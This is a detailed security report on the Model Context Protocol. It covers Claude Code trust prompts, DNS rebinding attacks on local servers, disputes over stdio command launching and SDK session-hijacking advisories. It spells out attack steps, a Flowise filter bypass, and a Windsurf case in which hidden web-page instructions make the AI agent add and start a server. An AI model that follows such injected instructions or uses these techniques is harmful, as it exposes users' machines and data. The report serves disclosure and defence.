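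This position has merit. Developers who trust a project usually go on to build and run it, which gives its code the same access to their machine as a malicious MCP server would have, so a second prompt would add little. But people also use coding assistants to inspect unfamiliar code before deciding whether to run it. A general question about trust doesn't let them allow inspection without also allowing the code to run, as the three-way dialog that Anthropic removed did.

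Utevsky accepts Anthropic's right to draw the boundary there but objects to the wording. Anthropic also treats comparable settings more strictly. If a project tries to switch off Claude Code's permission prompts, the user gets a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. A project's settings file cannot enable the feature that publishes a session's output as a private web page, yet it can approve the project's own MCP servers without a separate warning. Anthropic replied that the stricter treatment of the permission setting is an extra layer of defence in another part of the product, so its absence elsewhere is not a missing boundary. That explains the difference, but a user who sees no warning about MCP servers will reasonably assume there is less risk.

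There is little evidence on whether users read these prompts. Utevsky writes that developers click through general trust questions dozens of times a week, but gives no figures to support this. The most telling evidence is that Donenfeld and Vanunu misunderstood what "Yes, proceed" would do even while studying the hooks dialog closely. Two researchers are too few for an estimate, but Anthropic agreed in its advisory that the text was unclear. A prompt can therefore fail even when users read it, and improving the wording takes less effort than teaching every developer to be suspicious.

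More approval prompts are not always an improvement. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code began asking on 3 November 2026 before a web request or shell command sent out the user's account email address. Six days later, Anthropic replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal for a much narrower set of commands, so that other work would no longer be interrupted. On 30 October, it had also made an existing approval screen stricter. Users can no longer approve a call from the list of recently blocked actions if they cannot read it in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short. This directly addresses the kind of hidden text that Invariant Labs used in Cursor's dialogs in April 2025, though the changelog cites no disclosure.

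The 9 November release also removed the permission prompt for MCP tool calls made by Claude Code mods, which are small add-ons that users or Claude itself can write. The user gets no prompt even if their own rules require one. Only a rule that forbids the call outright, or a company policy, still blocks it.

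## Web pages that reach local servers: a default reversed in December 2025

An approval prompt protects the user only until the server starts. A local server that uses Streamable HTTP then waits for requests at an address on the user's computer. Other programs on the computer can send those requests, including the web browser, which runs code from every site the user visits. A web page could use a technique called DNS rebinding to call a local MCP server's tools without the user noticing. The specification has had a rule against this since at least March 2025, but no official SDK is known to have enforced it by default before December 2025.

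### How the attack works

Suppose Ana runs a server that searches her private notes. It listens at `http://127.0.0.1:8000`. The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, always refers to the computer making the connection. The server has no login because nobody else uses her computer.

Browsers normally stop websites from exchanging messages with such a server. A site's origin consists of its protocol (`http` or `https`), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read replies only from its own page's origin, unless the other server's response headers allow it to read them. MCP messages are written in JSON, and a browser checks that the other server allows it before letting a script send JSON to a different origin. Ana's server never allows this.

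DNS, the system that translates names such as `example.com` into numerical addresses, gives an attacker a way around the policy. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes the central trick, a name that leads first to a public address and then to the victim's own machine. Against Ana's server, it works as follows:

1. Ana opens a page at `http://attacker.example:8000`. The attacker controls the DNS record for this name, which for now points to the attacker's web server.
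2. Once the page and its script have loaded, the attacker changes the record to 127.0.0.1.
3. The script sends a request to `attacker.example:8000`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ana's own computer, where her notes server is listening.
4. The browser tells sites apart by name, so it treats this as a page contacting its own site. It skips the permission request and lets the script read the reply.
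5. The script calls the search tool and sends Ana's notes to the attacker.

Setting the server to accept connections only from its own machine doesn't help, because the browser runs on that machine. The CORS response headers that control which other sites may read replies don't help either. According to Materialize's *validate_origin*, the browser never asks for permission after a rebinding, because the request no longer counts as going to another site.

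The server can still recognise the attack from two headers that the browser adds to the request. The Host header contains the hostname in the requested URL, and the Origin header identifies the site whose script sent the request. In step 3 both contain `attacker.example`, and the script cannot change them. A server that accepts only local names in these headers will refuse the request.

### Host or Origin?

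The specification mentions only the Origin header. In a June 2025 code review on GitHub, a participant, jgrandja, objected that this header can be missing, depending on the browser and the type of request. DNS rebinding changes the IP address that a domain name resolves to, so jgrandja wanted servers to check the name, which is in the Host header.

Desktop applications and command-line tools don't send an Origin header, according to the documentation of ConduitMcp, an unofficial MCP library. A server that refused every request without one would therefore lock out most legitimate clients. Browsers do attach Origin to POST requests, which carry MCP messages, even when a page contacts its own site. They may omit it from GET requests, which clients could use to open a stream of server messages until the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed that option.

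But a Host check misses a simpler attack. If a page sends a request straight to `127.0.0.1:8000`, without any rebinding, the Host header is correct and only Origin shows where the request came from. The browser hides the reply from the page's script, but the server still acts on the request, which could tell a tool to delete a file. Browsers normally prevent this by asking the server for permission before they send a message labelled as JSON. The official Go SDK also accepted messages without that label, so a page could send a request that needed no permission. OSV's *GHSA-89xv-2j6f-qhc8* (2026), published on 19 March, lists a severity of 7.1 for this flaw. There is therefore good reason to check both headers on a local server.

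### A warning from MCP Inspector

The first prominent case involved MCP Inspector, the project's tool for testing and debugging servers. The tool consists of a page in the developer's browser and a proxy, a local program that starts MCP servers on request. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) explains that the proxy did not authenticate requests. A malicious website could therefore make it start any program on the developer's computer, which is why the flaw's severity was rated 9.4 out of 10.

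The security company Oligo showed that DNS rebinding was one way to reach the MCP Inspector's proxy. Its researcher Avi Lumelsky published the findings on 27 June 2025 in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, which called the flaw one of the first critical ones in Anthropic's MCP software. According to the security company SOCRadar, another researcher had reported the flaw on 26 March, and Oligo reported it on 18 April. Version 0.14.1 of the Inspector, released in June, required a session token and checked both headers.

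The repair covered only the Inspector. For servers built with the official SDKs, developers still had to turn on similar checks themselves.

### A required check that was off by default

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol already contains the binding Origin rule and gives DNS rebinding as the reason. That version came out on the same day as the first Inspector report, so the report cannot have prompted the rule. The specification also recommends that local servers listen only on 127.0.0.1 and that all servers authenticate connections. Authentication would also stop the attack on Ana's notes, because the attacker's page has no access token.

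Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), from the June version, repeats all three points. Neither text specifies what a server must do with a request that fails the check, so a server that logged a foreign Origin and then answered anyway could arguably count as having validated the header.

The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol closed this gap by requiring servers to respond with 403 (Forbidden) if the Origin header is present and invalid. A desktop client that does not send the header therefore does not trigger the refusal. Developers still decide which origins are valid.

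The Model Context Protocol changelog lists this as a minor clarification made in PR 1439 and cites no flaw. The clarification came out a week before the SDK advisories. The maintainers may already have been working on those advisories, because GitHub reserved the CVE number for the Python flaw only three days after the clarification's release, but a link between the change and a disclosure has not been shown.

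The TypeScript and Python SDKs could validate both headers, but only if the server's developer enabled the check. The TypeScript developers had left it off by default so that existing servers would keep working. Enabling it by default for public servers would also have been difficult, because an SDK cannot determine the names under which they are reachable. A list containing only `localhost` would make a server at `api.example.com` block all of its users. But the same default applied to servers on localhost, where the right names were predictable, so their developers had to know about DNS rebinding to benefit from the protection.

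### The new default

On 2 December 2025 the maintainers published an advisory for each of the two SDKs. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry for the TypeScript flaw, *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*, lists GitHub's severity score of 7.6 and the fixed version, 1.24.0. A server was vulnerable if it ran on localhost over HTTP, had no authentication and had not enabled the protection. Servers using stdio were safe because they have no web address.

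Both records classify the flaw as an insecure default, so the maintainers accepted that the default itself was the defect, even though developers could have changed it. The link between the disclosure and the fix is documented.

In TypeScript, the new default covers only servers that developers create with `createMcpExpressApp()` and bind to localhost, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025). Many developers set up Express, a popular web server framework, themselves. They have to install version 1.24.0 of the SDK and also add `hostHeaderValidation()`. If they only upgrade, a scanner that compares version numbers will report the flaw as fixed while the server remains exposed.

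The Python flaw, CVE-2025-66416, has the same severity, and NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* gives 1.23.0 as the fixed version. The new default covers servers built with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface, when they run on localhost. Developers who use the lower-level parts of the SDK must configure the protection themselves, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025).

According to *Transport Security*, a proposed page for the Python documentation, the SDK automatically switches the protection on only when the developer creates the app for `127.0.0.1`, `localhost` or `::1` (the IPv6 equivalent). A server that listens on all of the computer's network addresses doesn't get this automatic protection, although the browser can still reach it through `127.0.0.1`. The developer of such a server already isn't following one of the specification's recommendations, and so is perhaps less likely than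 most to have configured the check by hand.

The protection can also block legitimate requests. A developer who reaches a local server under a name that is not on the list gets the error "421 Invalid Host header", which is hard to understand without some knowledge of the attack. A contributor proposing a change to the Python client on GitHub reported that some servers reject the client's first request because it has no Origin header, and the client then hangs. These servers are stricter than the specification, which requires servers to refuse a request only when the header is present and invalid. The proposal was still open in July 2026.

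### The same flaw in other SDKs

The December advisories described the problem clearly enough for anyone to look for it elsewhere. At least four more official SDKs had it.

| SDK | CVE | First public advisory | Days after 2 December 2025 | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | 2 December 2025 | 0 | 7.6 | 1.24.0 |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | 2 December 2025 | 0 | 7.6 | 1.23.0 |
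| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | 30 March 2026 | 118 | 7.6 | 1.4.0 |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | 7 April 2026 | 126 | 7.6 | 1.0.0 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | 29 April 2026 | 148 | 8.8 | 1.4.0 |
| Ruby | CVE-2026-63118 | 17 July 2026 | 227 | 6.9 | 0.23.0 |

The Rust flaw's score is higher partly because it uses an older edition of the scoring system. GitLab gives the TypeScript flaw 8.1 under that edition. Some users also had a fix sooner than the dates suggest, because a release can come out before its advisory. The Rust fix, for example, was available on 9 April, almost three weeks before the advisory.

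GitHub's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Go SDK* (2026) describes the Go flaw in nearly the same words as the TypeScript advisory, but the Go fix is broader. According to the proposed change on GitHub, the Go SDK checks the Host header of every request that arrives through localhost, even when the server listens on all network addresses. The change cites the section on local servers in the project's security guidance.

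Java's advisory is the only one of the six known to state that its own SDK violated the specification. GitHub's *Java-SDK has a DNS Rebinding Vulnerability* (2026) states that versions before 1.0.0 did not validate Origin at all, "in violation of the MCP specification". PT Security's *PT-2026-31030* (2026) credits the report to Jlleitschuh. Some of the Java work had started earlier, in response to a GitHub issue titled "Return HTTP 403 when Origin header is invalid". Commits for that issue date from February 2026, and its title closely follows the wording of the specification's November 2025 clarification, so the clarification probably led to at least part of the work.

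The Java advisory also covers servers on other machines in a private network. An attacker can point the name in step 2 at any address that the victim's browser can reach, such as a colleague's computer or an internal company server. The localhost defaults in the TypeScript, Python and Go SDKs do not apply to these servers.

By default, the Rust SDK compares the Host header of every request with a list of permitted names, wherever the server runs, according to GitHub's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*. Operators of public servers have to add their own names or turn the check off. This protects more servers than a default that depends on where the server runs, but it can break a public server on upgrade. The developers left the Origin check for later because, according to the advisory, checking Host was enough to stop DNS rebinding. By the start of May 2026, they were adding log messages for rejections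 based on either header, according to a change on GitHub (2026).

The Ruby SDK checked neither header before version 0.23.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-63118*. The advisory text reproduced by DevGuard reports that a search of the whole library found no such check. The SDK's examples did include CORS settings, but these do not stop this attack, as Materialize explained. Snyk's *DNS Rebinding Affecting mcp package* (2026) credits three finders and dates the disclosure to 17 July, more than seven months after the first two advisories.

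Even in the Python SDK, the protection settings had no effect on a third web transport, which the project had deprecated. This transport used WebSocket, a technology for keeping a connection open in both directions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026), dated 23 July, gives this flaw the same severity of 7.6, and NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2300* lists the fixed version as 1.28.1.

No equivalent advisory appears to be public for the C#, PHP, Kotlin or Swift SDKs, but that does not show that their servers are safe by default. The C# documentation on GitHub warns that the web server normally used with the SDK does not validate the Host header, and tells developers to set the permitted names. The PHP SDK includes a component, *DnsRebindingProtectionMiddleware*, that checks the Origin header when it is present and Host when it is not. This resolves jgrandja's objection, but the component is optional.

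Outside the official SDKs, OSV's *CVE-2026-81092* records the same flaw in the library mcp-go. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a server whose new list of permitted hosts accepts every hostname unless the operator changes it.

### Coordinating disclosure

The Model Context Protocol's rules for security reports require the maintainers who receive one to assess whether other official SDKs have the same flaw. They then coordinate with the maintainers of those SDKs so that all fixes and advisories can come out together. The stated aim is to avoid leaving some SDKs exposed after others have published.

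The timing for TypeScript and Python fits this policy closely. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) and MITRE's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Python SDK* (2025) show that the two CVE records appeared two minutes apart. The other four SDKs had the outcome the policy is meant to prevent. Attackers could read a full description of the flaw for almost four months before Go users got an advisory, and for almost eight months before Ruby users did.

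The policy page is undated, so the maintainers may have written it after December 2025, possibly because of this episode. They may also have checked the other SDKs privately and misjudged them. But the later discoveries needed no new technique. A developer could have found the Ruby flaw by searching the code for the names of the two headers, as its finders did. The pattern was also well known within the project by April, since OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) lists the TypeScript, Python, Go and Java advisories as examples of the same problem.

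The policy also says that when the specification itself is at fault, the SDK maintainers are supposed to raise the matter with the specification's maintainers. There was some reason to do so here, because the fixes in the TypeScript, Go and Rust SDKs relied on the Host header, which the specification's security rules for Streamable HTTP do not mention. The specification's July 2026 version kept the Origin rule of November 2025 and added no Host check.

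## The dispute over launching local commands, January to July 2026

A client starts a stdio server by running a command, so whoever chooses that command can run any program on the machine. This risk is separate from DNS rebinding, which does not affect stdio servers. In January 2026 the security company OX Security asked Anthropic to limit what the official SDKs would run. Anthropic declined because it considers running commands an explicit part of how stdio servers work.

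### Run first, check afterwards

In the official Python SDK, the `StdioServerParameters` structure holds the launch command for a stdio server. Cantina quotes its main fields from the source code: `command` is the program to run, `args` lists its arguments, and `env` holds any environment variables. For a server stored in `myapp.py`, `command` would be `python` and `args` would contain `myapp.py`.

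The client then does the following:

1. It has the operating system start the program.
2. It sends an MCP message to the program's standard input.
3. If a valid MCP reply comes back, it begins to use the server's tools.
4. If no valid reply comes back, it reports an error.

If the command deletes a folder, the folder is gone before the client detects that the program was not an MCP server. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* presents this as part of the flaw, along with the lack of any warning to the developer.

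A client has to start a program and send it a message to find out whether it supports MCP. A malicious program could send a valid reply, so checking sooner would not make an unsafe command safe. The dispute is therefore about who may choose the command.

### What the researchers found

OX Security researchers Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, Mustafa Naamnih, Nir Zadok and Roni Bar began the research in November 2025 and published it on 15 April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. To find products that let outsiders influence the command, they read source code, searched the internet for exposed installations and tried commands on live services. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers, and at least ten CVE numbers.

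The simplest case was LangFlow, IBM's open-source tool for building AI workflows in a web browser. Its settings page let users add stdio servers. Anyone who could reach an installation could get a session token without logging in and then submit a command. The researchers found 915 installations on the public internet. They reported the flaw on 11 January, but the maintainers did not acknowledge it directly until 18 March.

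Letta AI, a platform for building agents with memory, offered only web transports in its form, but the software behind the form also accepted stdio. The researchers logged in, changed the connection type in a request from the form, and ran a command on Letta's production servers. Letta has since fixed its official site.

Flowise, another tool with a web interface, already had a filter to prevent this problem. It allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One permitted program was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and also has an option for running other commands. The researchers used that option to bypass the filter in one step.

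The AI agent in the coding assistant Windsurf could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. Hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent add a server, which Windsurf then started without asking the user. OX Security calls this attack "zero-click", although the user in its demonstration first copies a prompt from the attacker's site. According to its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, the other coding assistants with this problem required at least one approval, so by their vendors' standards the problem was not a vulnerability in those products.

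The table lists eight of the products with CVE numbers.

| Product | CVE | Who could supply the command | Status in OX's April report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A logged-in user | Fixed |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Anyone who registered an account | Fixed |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Someone who altered a request from the form | Fixed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | A user who defined a task | Warning added |
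| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | A visitor without a login, or a web page the user opened | Reported |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | A visitor without a login | Reported |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | A visitor without a login | Reported |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | A web page the agent read | Reported |

Keeping a tool like GPT Researcher off the public internet is not enough to protect it. A malicious web page could make a copy running on the user's own computer execute a command, much as other pages had done with MCP Inspector.

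The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 directories of MCP servers. Nine published it without a security review, according to BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. GitHub rejected it, and Cline did not respond. This is a weakness in the directories more than in the SDKs, because a user who installs a malicious server from a directory has chosen to run it, and an ordinary launch command would start it.

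### How OX reached its figures

OX's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers are much less well supported than these cases. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post on OX's findings, lists 73 million downloads for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a separate library that shares its name with part of the SDK. Their total of 152 million is presumably the source of "150M+". But LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python SDK, so one installation can count twice. A download also creates this risk only if the application lets the wrong person choose a command.

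The researchers extrapolated the figure of 200,000 from 7,374 servers they found through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. The figure is about 27 times that count, and OX does not explain the multiplier in its announcement. Shodan cannot detect a stdio server, which has no network address, so the researchers must have found applications that can start one. Such an application may be safe if only its administrator can add servers.

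These distinctions blurred as the story spread. OX reported "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances in total, while BD TechTalks reported more than 200,000 potentially exposed public servers. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, found OX's report worth reading but thought the headline could lead readers to expect a broader technical finding. The best evidence is that the researchers ran commands on six production platforms, because those tests covered the complete attack.

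### Four proposals

OX argued that Anthropic could protect thousands of applications by changing the SDKs once, instead of relying on every developer to filter input correctly. Many of those developers are not security specialists, and some rely on AI coding tools that reproduce the usual pattern. OX had a commercial interest, since its announcement advertises a product feature that detects this pattern in customers' code.

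Its first proposal was manifest-only execution. An application would keep a fixed file of approved servers, each with a short name and a command, and users could choose only from those names. This would have stopped the attacks on LangFlow and Letta, provided strangers could not edit the file. It would not have stopped the attack on Windsurf, in which the attacker's instructions made the agent edit such a file. Users of a web application could also no longer add their own local servers, though they could still connect to remote ones.

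The second was a command allowlist in the SDKs that would block high-risk programs by default. OX's own success against Flowise is a strong argument against relying on such a list. Many MCP servers start through general-purpose programs such as `python` and `npx`, which can run almost anything, so an effective filter would have to interpret the arguments passed to every permitted program.

Some developers have built allowlists anyway. llmist's *MCP Security* describes one that rejects spaces and shell symbols in the command unless the developer marks the server as trusted. That forces developers to pass arguments separately, but the Flowise attack already passed them that way, so this check alone would not have stopped it. The llmist documentation calls the allowlist necessary but not sufficient, since it does not sandbox the program.

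OX's third proposal was a "dangerous mode". Developers would have to set a flag, such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, before the SDK would run an arbitrary command. Bustan told BD TechTalks that this would preserve the protocol's usefulness because developers could still enable any command they needed. Reviewers and automated tools could also search a program's code for the flag.

The SDK receives only text, so the command `python` looks the same whether the developer wrote it in the program or a stranger typed it into a form. The SDK would therefore have to require the flag for every command outside a fixed list. Every host that lets users add their own servers would have to set the flag permanently, and many programs would stop working until their developers added it. Still, a developer building a public form would have to type the word "unsafe" first, which is more warning than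 the current SDK gives.

The fourth proposal was that directories require a security manifest for each server. The manifest would list the files and network resources the server needs and be signed by a developer whose identity the directory had verified. This could make attackers easier to trace. But a verified developer can still publish a harmful server, and the list protects users only if a sandbox enforces it.

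### Anthropic's reply

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that running the command was an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat, however, attributes the description of the design as a secure default to OX, and reports that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". Anthropic published no separate statement and did not answer VentureBeat's questions.

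The argument, as VentureBeat sets it out, is that a stdio client exists to start programs on the machine where someone configured it. Anyone who can edit that configuration already has authority to run commands there. Restricting the launch command in the protocol would either break legitimate servers or move the attack into the program that the command starts. Applications that accept settings from other people therefore have to control that input themselves.

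Other maintainers took the same position. LangChain, whose library passes commands to the SDK, said application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input. FastMCP's maintainers replied that the specification called for starting a program. Some vendors pointed out that their products ran the commands in a sandbox. OX Security accepted that this protected other users' data, but noted that attackers could still use the vendor's machines to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

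Anthropic did change one document. VentureBeat reported that nine days after OX's first message, so apparently on 16 January, Anthropic updated a SECURITY.md file, the usual name for a software project's security policy, to recommend caution with stdio adapters. The researchers said the change "didn't fix anything". Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, gave Anthropic some credit for the update but told VentureBeat that guidance was no substitute for an architectural control.

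This edit is probably linked to OX's report. It came soon after the report and dealt with the same subject, but Anthropic has not publicly connected the two.

### A settings file and a public form

Anthropic's reasoning fits well when users configure servers on their own computers. Suppose Ana adds a notes server to the settings of an assistant on her laptop. She types the launch command herself, and she could run the same command in a terminal. If the SDK refused the command, she would lose a useful server and gain nothing, because she already has full control of her account.

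It fits less well when somebody else writes the file. The Windsurf agent had permission to edit Ana's settings, but Ana had not necessarily agreed to everything a web page might tell the agent to add. A downloaded project raises the same problem, which is why coding assistants ask users whether they trust it. In both cases the host can protect the user by blocking the agent's access to the file, or by showing the new command and waiting for approval. The SDK cannot easily do this because it usually receives the command only after the host has read the file.

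Suppose Ana's company runs a LangFlow installation that anyone on the internet can open. A stranger types a command into the form, and the command runs on the company's server with LangFlow's privileges. The stranger has no authority over that server and can fill in the form only because LangFlow's developers forgot, or chose not, to restrict it. In this case, access to the configuration does not imply permission to run commands.

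Requiring a login, as LiteLLM did, only partly solves the problem. A company may want to let an employee connect a calendar tool without also letting that employee run programs on a shared server, where other people's API keys may be stored. Applications need separate permissions for these two actions. A hosted service could also disable stdio completely, which would have protected Letta, whose form did not offer stdio as an option.

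So the application has to fix the public form, as Anthropic argued. Earlier cases support this. OX lists CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector and CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor as examples of the same core issue. The developers of both products fixed the flaws in the products themselves, without any new limit in the SDK on which commands it would run.

But OX's cases also show many teams making the same mistake with the same function, which weakens the claim that the default is secure. In December 2025 the SDK maintainers had accepted that leaving DNS rebinding protection off by default was a flaw. A safe default was much easier to find in that case, though, because the SDK could predict the correct host names for a local web server, whereas it cannot predict which commands are legitimate.

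Anthropic had good technical grounds for rejecting an allowlist, but its case against a dangerous-mode flag is weaker. Such a flag would warn the developers who most need it as they write the code, although it would not make any command safe. The burden would fall mainly on existing applications, and the maintainers of the Rust SDK accepted a comparable burden in April 2026, when their new Host check risked breaking some public servers.

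### What the project excludes from its security policy

The project's written policy explicitly defines the boundary around stdio. Security reports about the specification or an official SDK can cover issues such as injection, login bypasses, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data. The policy page refers to a full SECURITY.md in the specification's repository, which contains the trust model and a list of intentional behaviours that do not count as vulnerabilities. The Python SDK has a separate file, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, with instructions for reporting flaws.

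The trust model for stdio is based on the client launching the server on the same machine, often with the same privileges. A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, and a malicious client can already control or stop the server because it owns the process. The SDK therefore does not defend either one against the other.

The policy page applies this most specifically to denial of service. If a server can only crash its client, make it hang or use up its memory over stdio, the report is an ordinary bug report. The same applies if a client can only do these things to a server.

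One of the two exceptions covers SDK code that an attacker can also reach through a remote transport. Suppose a malformed message crashes the part of the SDK that reads incoming messages. If only a local server can send that message over stdio, the project treats the crash as an ordinary bug. If the same code also reads messages over Streamable HTTP, a stranger could crash a remote service, so the report is in scope.

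The other exception is a sandbox escape. A user might run a server inside a container, a restricted environment without access to personal files. If a flaw in the SDK let the server break out, the server would gain access it did not have before, so the project would accept a report of the flaw. But whoever set up the container is still responsible for the isolation, because according to the policy the stdio transport "is not a sandbox".

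This policy is reasonable for two programs that one user has chosen to run together. It does not settle the LangFlow case, where the attacker is a third person who tells the client what to launch. The trust model explains why the SDK cannot contain a program once it is running, but not how an application should decide who may start one.

### Guidance for applications that launch servers

The project's Security Best Practices page addresses that question more directly. Its section on proxies states that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable", then describes how an attack on a web page can give the attacker control of the whole machine through a service that starts MCP servers. Such a service SHOULD sandbox the programs it starts, restrict their access to files, log each use of stdio and require additional authorization for potentially dangerous commands.

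All four measures would help an application like LangFlow, but the section describes a different attack. In that attack, an attacker first runs code in the user's client, for example through a malicious login address, and steals the token that protects the local proxy. The LangFlow attacker did not need to steal a token because the application gave one to anyone who asked.

A summary by spinchange, online in May, does not list this section among the page's subjects, so the maintainers may have added it after OX published its report. But no known evidence links the section to that report, and the attack it describes resembles the earlier flaws in login addresses and MCP Inspector more than what OX reported.

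The specification changed little. At a roundtable of MCP maintainers in New York in early April, two weeks before OX published, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that no single protocol would solve every security problem. The maintainers expected companies to put gateways, registries and access policies around MCP. VentureBeat reported that, by 1 May, the project had not changed the protocol or the SDKs in response to OX. There is no sign that it had adopted any of the four proposals by July.

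The July version drops the old handshake, so a client's first ordinary request shows whether a program supports MCP, but the program still has to start before it can answer. According to the new stdio rules, the same message format also works over other local channels, such as Unix domain sockets, which let programs on one machine exchange data. A client that connected this way to a running server would not need to launch anything, though developers would have to build the connection as a custom transport. A late-August draft of the next version keeps this wording.

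The project can return to the matter in the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group. The group's charter makes it responsible for discussing process isolation and the handling of secrets for stdio, where the login rules do not apply.

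## Shared and stolen sessions, and their removal in July 2026

A server on the stdio transport has one client, the program that launched it, but a server on the web may have thousands at once and must send each answer to the right one. Until July 2026, it could use sessions to tell clients apart. Between February and October 2026, the MCP project published six advisories about flaws in official SDKs that let one client read or disrupt another's work. The July version of the specification removed sessions, mainly for reasons other than these flaws.

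### What a session ID did

Under the older versions, a server could answer a client's first message with a session ID, such as `7f3c-91be`. The client then sent this ID in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of every later request. The server used it to find what it had stored for that client, such as a shopping cart or an open browser window.

A session ID shows which exchange a request belongs to, but only the access token shows who sent it. An attacker who learns Ana's session ID can put it in their own request, and a server that checks only the session ID will treat the attacker as Ana.

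The project's Security Best Practices page has covered this danger since June 2025. The copy at Glama also describes a less obvious attack on services whose machines share a message queue. The attacker sends one machine a message marked with Ana's session ID. That machine puts the message in the queue, and the machine connected to Ana's client delivers it. Her model then reads the attacker's text as if it came from a server she trusts.

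Under the page's binding rules, a server with a login MUST verify every request, MUST NOT use sessions for authentication and MUST use session IDs that are hard to guess. Tying each session ID to a user is only recommended (SHOULD). The page suggests storing session data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<session_id>`, with the user ID taken from the access token. If Ben sends Ana's session ID with his own token, the server looks for Ben's user ID joined to Ana's session ID and finds nothing. If session IDs aren't tied to users, a server can verify Ben's token, as the rules require, and still open Ana's session because the session ID matches.

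### Stolen session IDs in the Ruby and Python SDKs

The Ruby SDK kept one open stream per session, through which the server sent results and notifications to the client. GitHub's *Insufficient Session Binding Allows SSE Stream Hijacking via Session ID Replay* (2026), published on 27 March as GHSA-qvqr-5cv7-wh35, reports that when a second client opened a stream with the same session ID, the SDK replaced the first stream with the second. An attacker therefore needed only the session ID to start receiving everything meant for the victim. In the demonstration, a legitimate client received a notification every three seconds until the attacker's client connected and began receiving them instead.

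Version 0.9.2 fixed the Ruby flaw (CVE-2026-33946). According to the advisory, only two of the ten official SDKs, those for Go and C#, bound sessions to users, and most of the others checked only that the session ID existed. The project had recommended binding sessions to users nine months earlier.

The Python SDK was one of the eight. It refused a second stream for the same session, which the Ruby advisory mentions as a better example, but an attacker could still send ordinary requests. GitLab's *HTTP transports serve session requests without verifying the authenticated principal* (2026) dates the resulting advisory, CVE-2026-52869, to 16 July and gives a severity of 7.1.

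According to OSV's *HTTP transports serve session requests without verifying the authenticated principal* (2026), a client logged in as Ben could send messages in Ana's session. Ben also received the answers if the server used Streamable HTTP, but with the project's older web transport they went to Ana. The Python SDK generates session IDs at random, so Ben would have to find Ana's ID in a log or by watching the network. The advisory does not apply to servers without a login, because they never separated their users.

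Since version 1.27.2, the Python SDK has recorded who created each session. Anyone else who tries to use the session gets the same "not found" reply as for a session that doesn't exist. By default, the SDK identifies the creator only by OAuth client, which may be a hosted assistant with thousands of users. To separate those users, the server's developer must have the token-checking code also pass on each user's identifier.

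The Python flaw was public well before July. Peter Alexander's proposal to remove sessions, dated 11 March, describes it and links to entry 2100 in the SDK's public tracker. Entry 2108, a later one, dates from February, so attackers could probably read about the flaw in entry 2100 by then, five months before most users got an advisory.

### Two requests numbered 0

The TypeScript SDK could send one client's data to another without any attacker or stolen session ID. GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (4 February 2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-25536.

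MCP clients number their requests so that they can match each answer to its question. The SDK's client counts up from 0, which makes the numbers unique for one client but not across clients. On the server, a transport object receives the requests and sends back the answers. Suppose the developer of Docs MCP, the document server from earlier examples, creates one such object at startup and uses it for everybody:

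1. Ana's client sends request 0, a search for salary reviews. The object records that answer 0 goes to Ana's connection.
2. While that search is running, Ben's client sends its own request 0, a search for the canteen menu. The object now records that answer 0 goes to Ben's connection, which overwrites the first entry.
3. Ana's search finishes. The object looks up number 0 and sends the salary reviews to Ben.
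4. Ben's client is waiting for an answer numbered 0, so it accepts this one and passes it to the model.

Request 0 was usually part of the handshake, but later request numbers collide in the same way. A leak requires the two requests to overlap in time, so it is most likely on a busy server with slow tools.

A developer could also share the server object, which holds the tools, among several transport objects. Progress reports and questions to the user could then go to whichever client had connected last. Ben might see a prompt to confirm a deletion that Ana had requested.

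The flaw affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and has a severity of 7.1, according to OSV's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026). Developers who created a new server and transport for each session were safe. The leak was most common on servers that ran without sessions, which is how every server runs under the July 2026 version.

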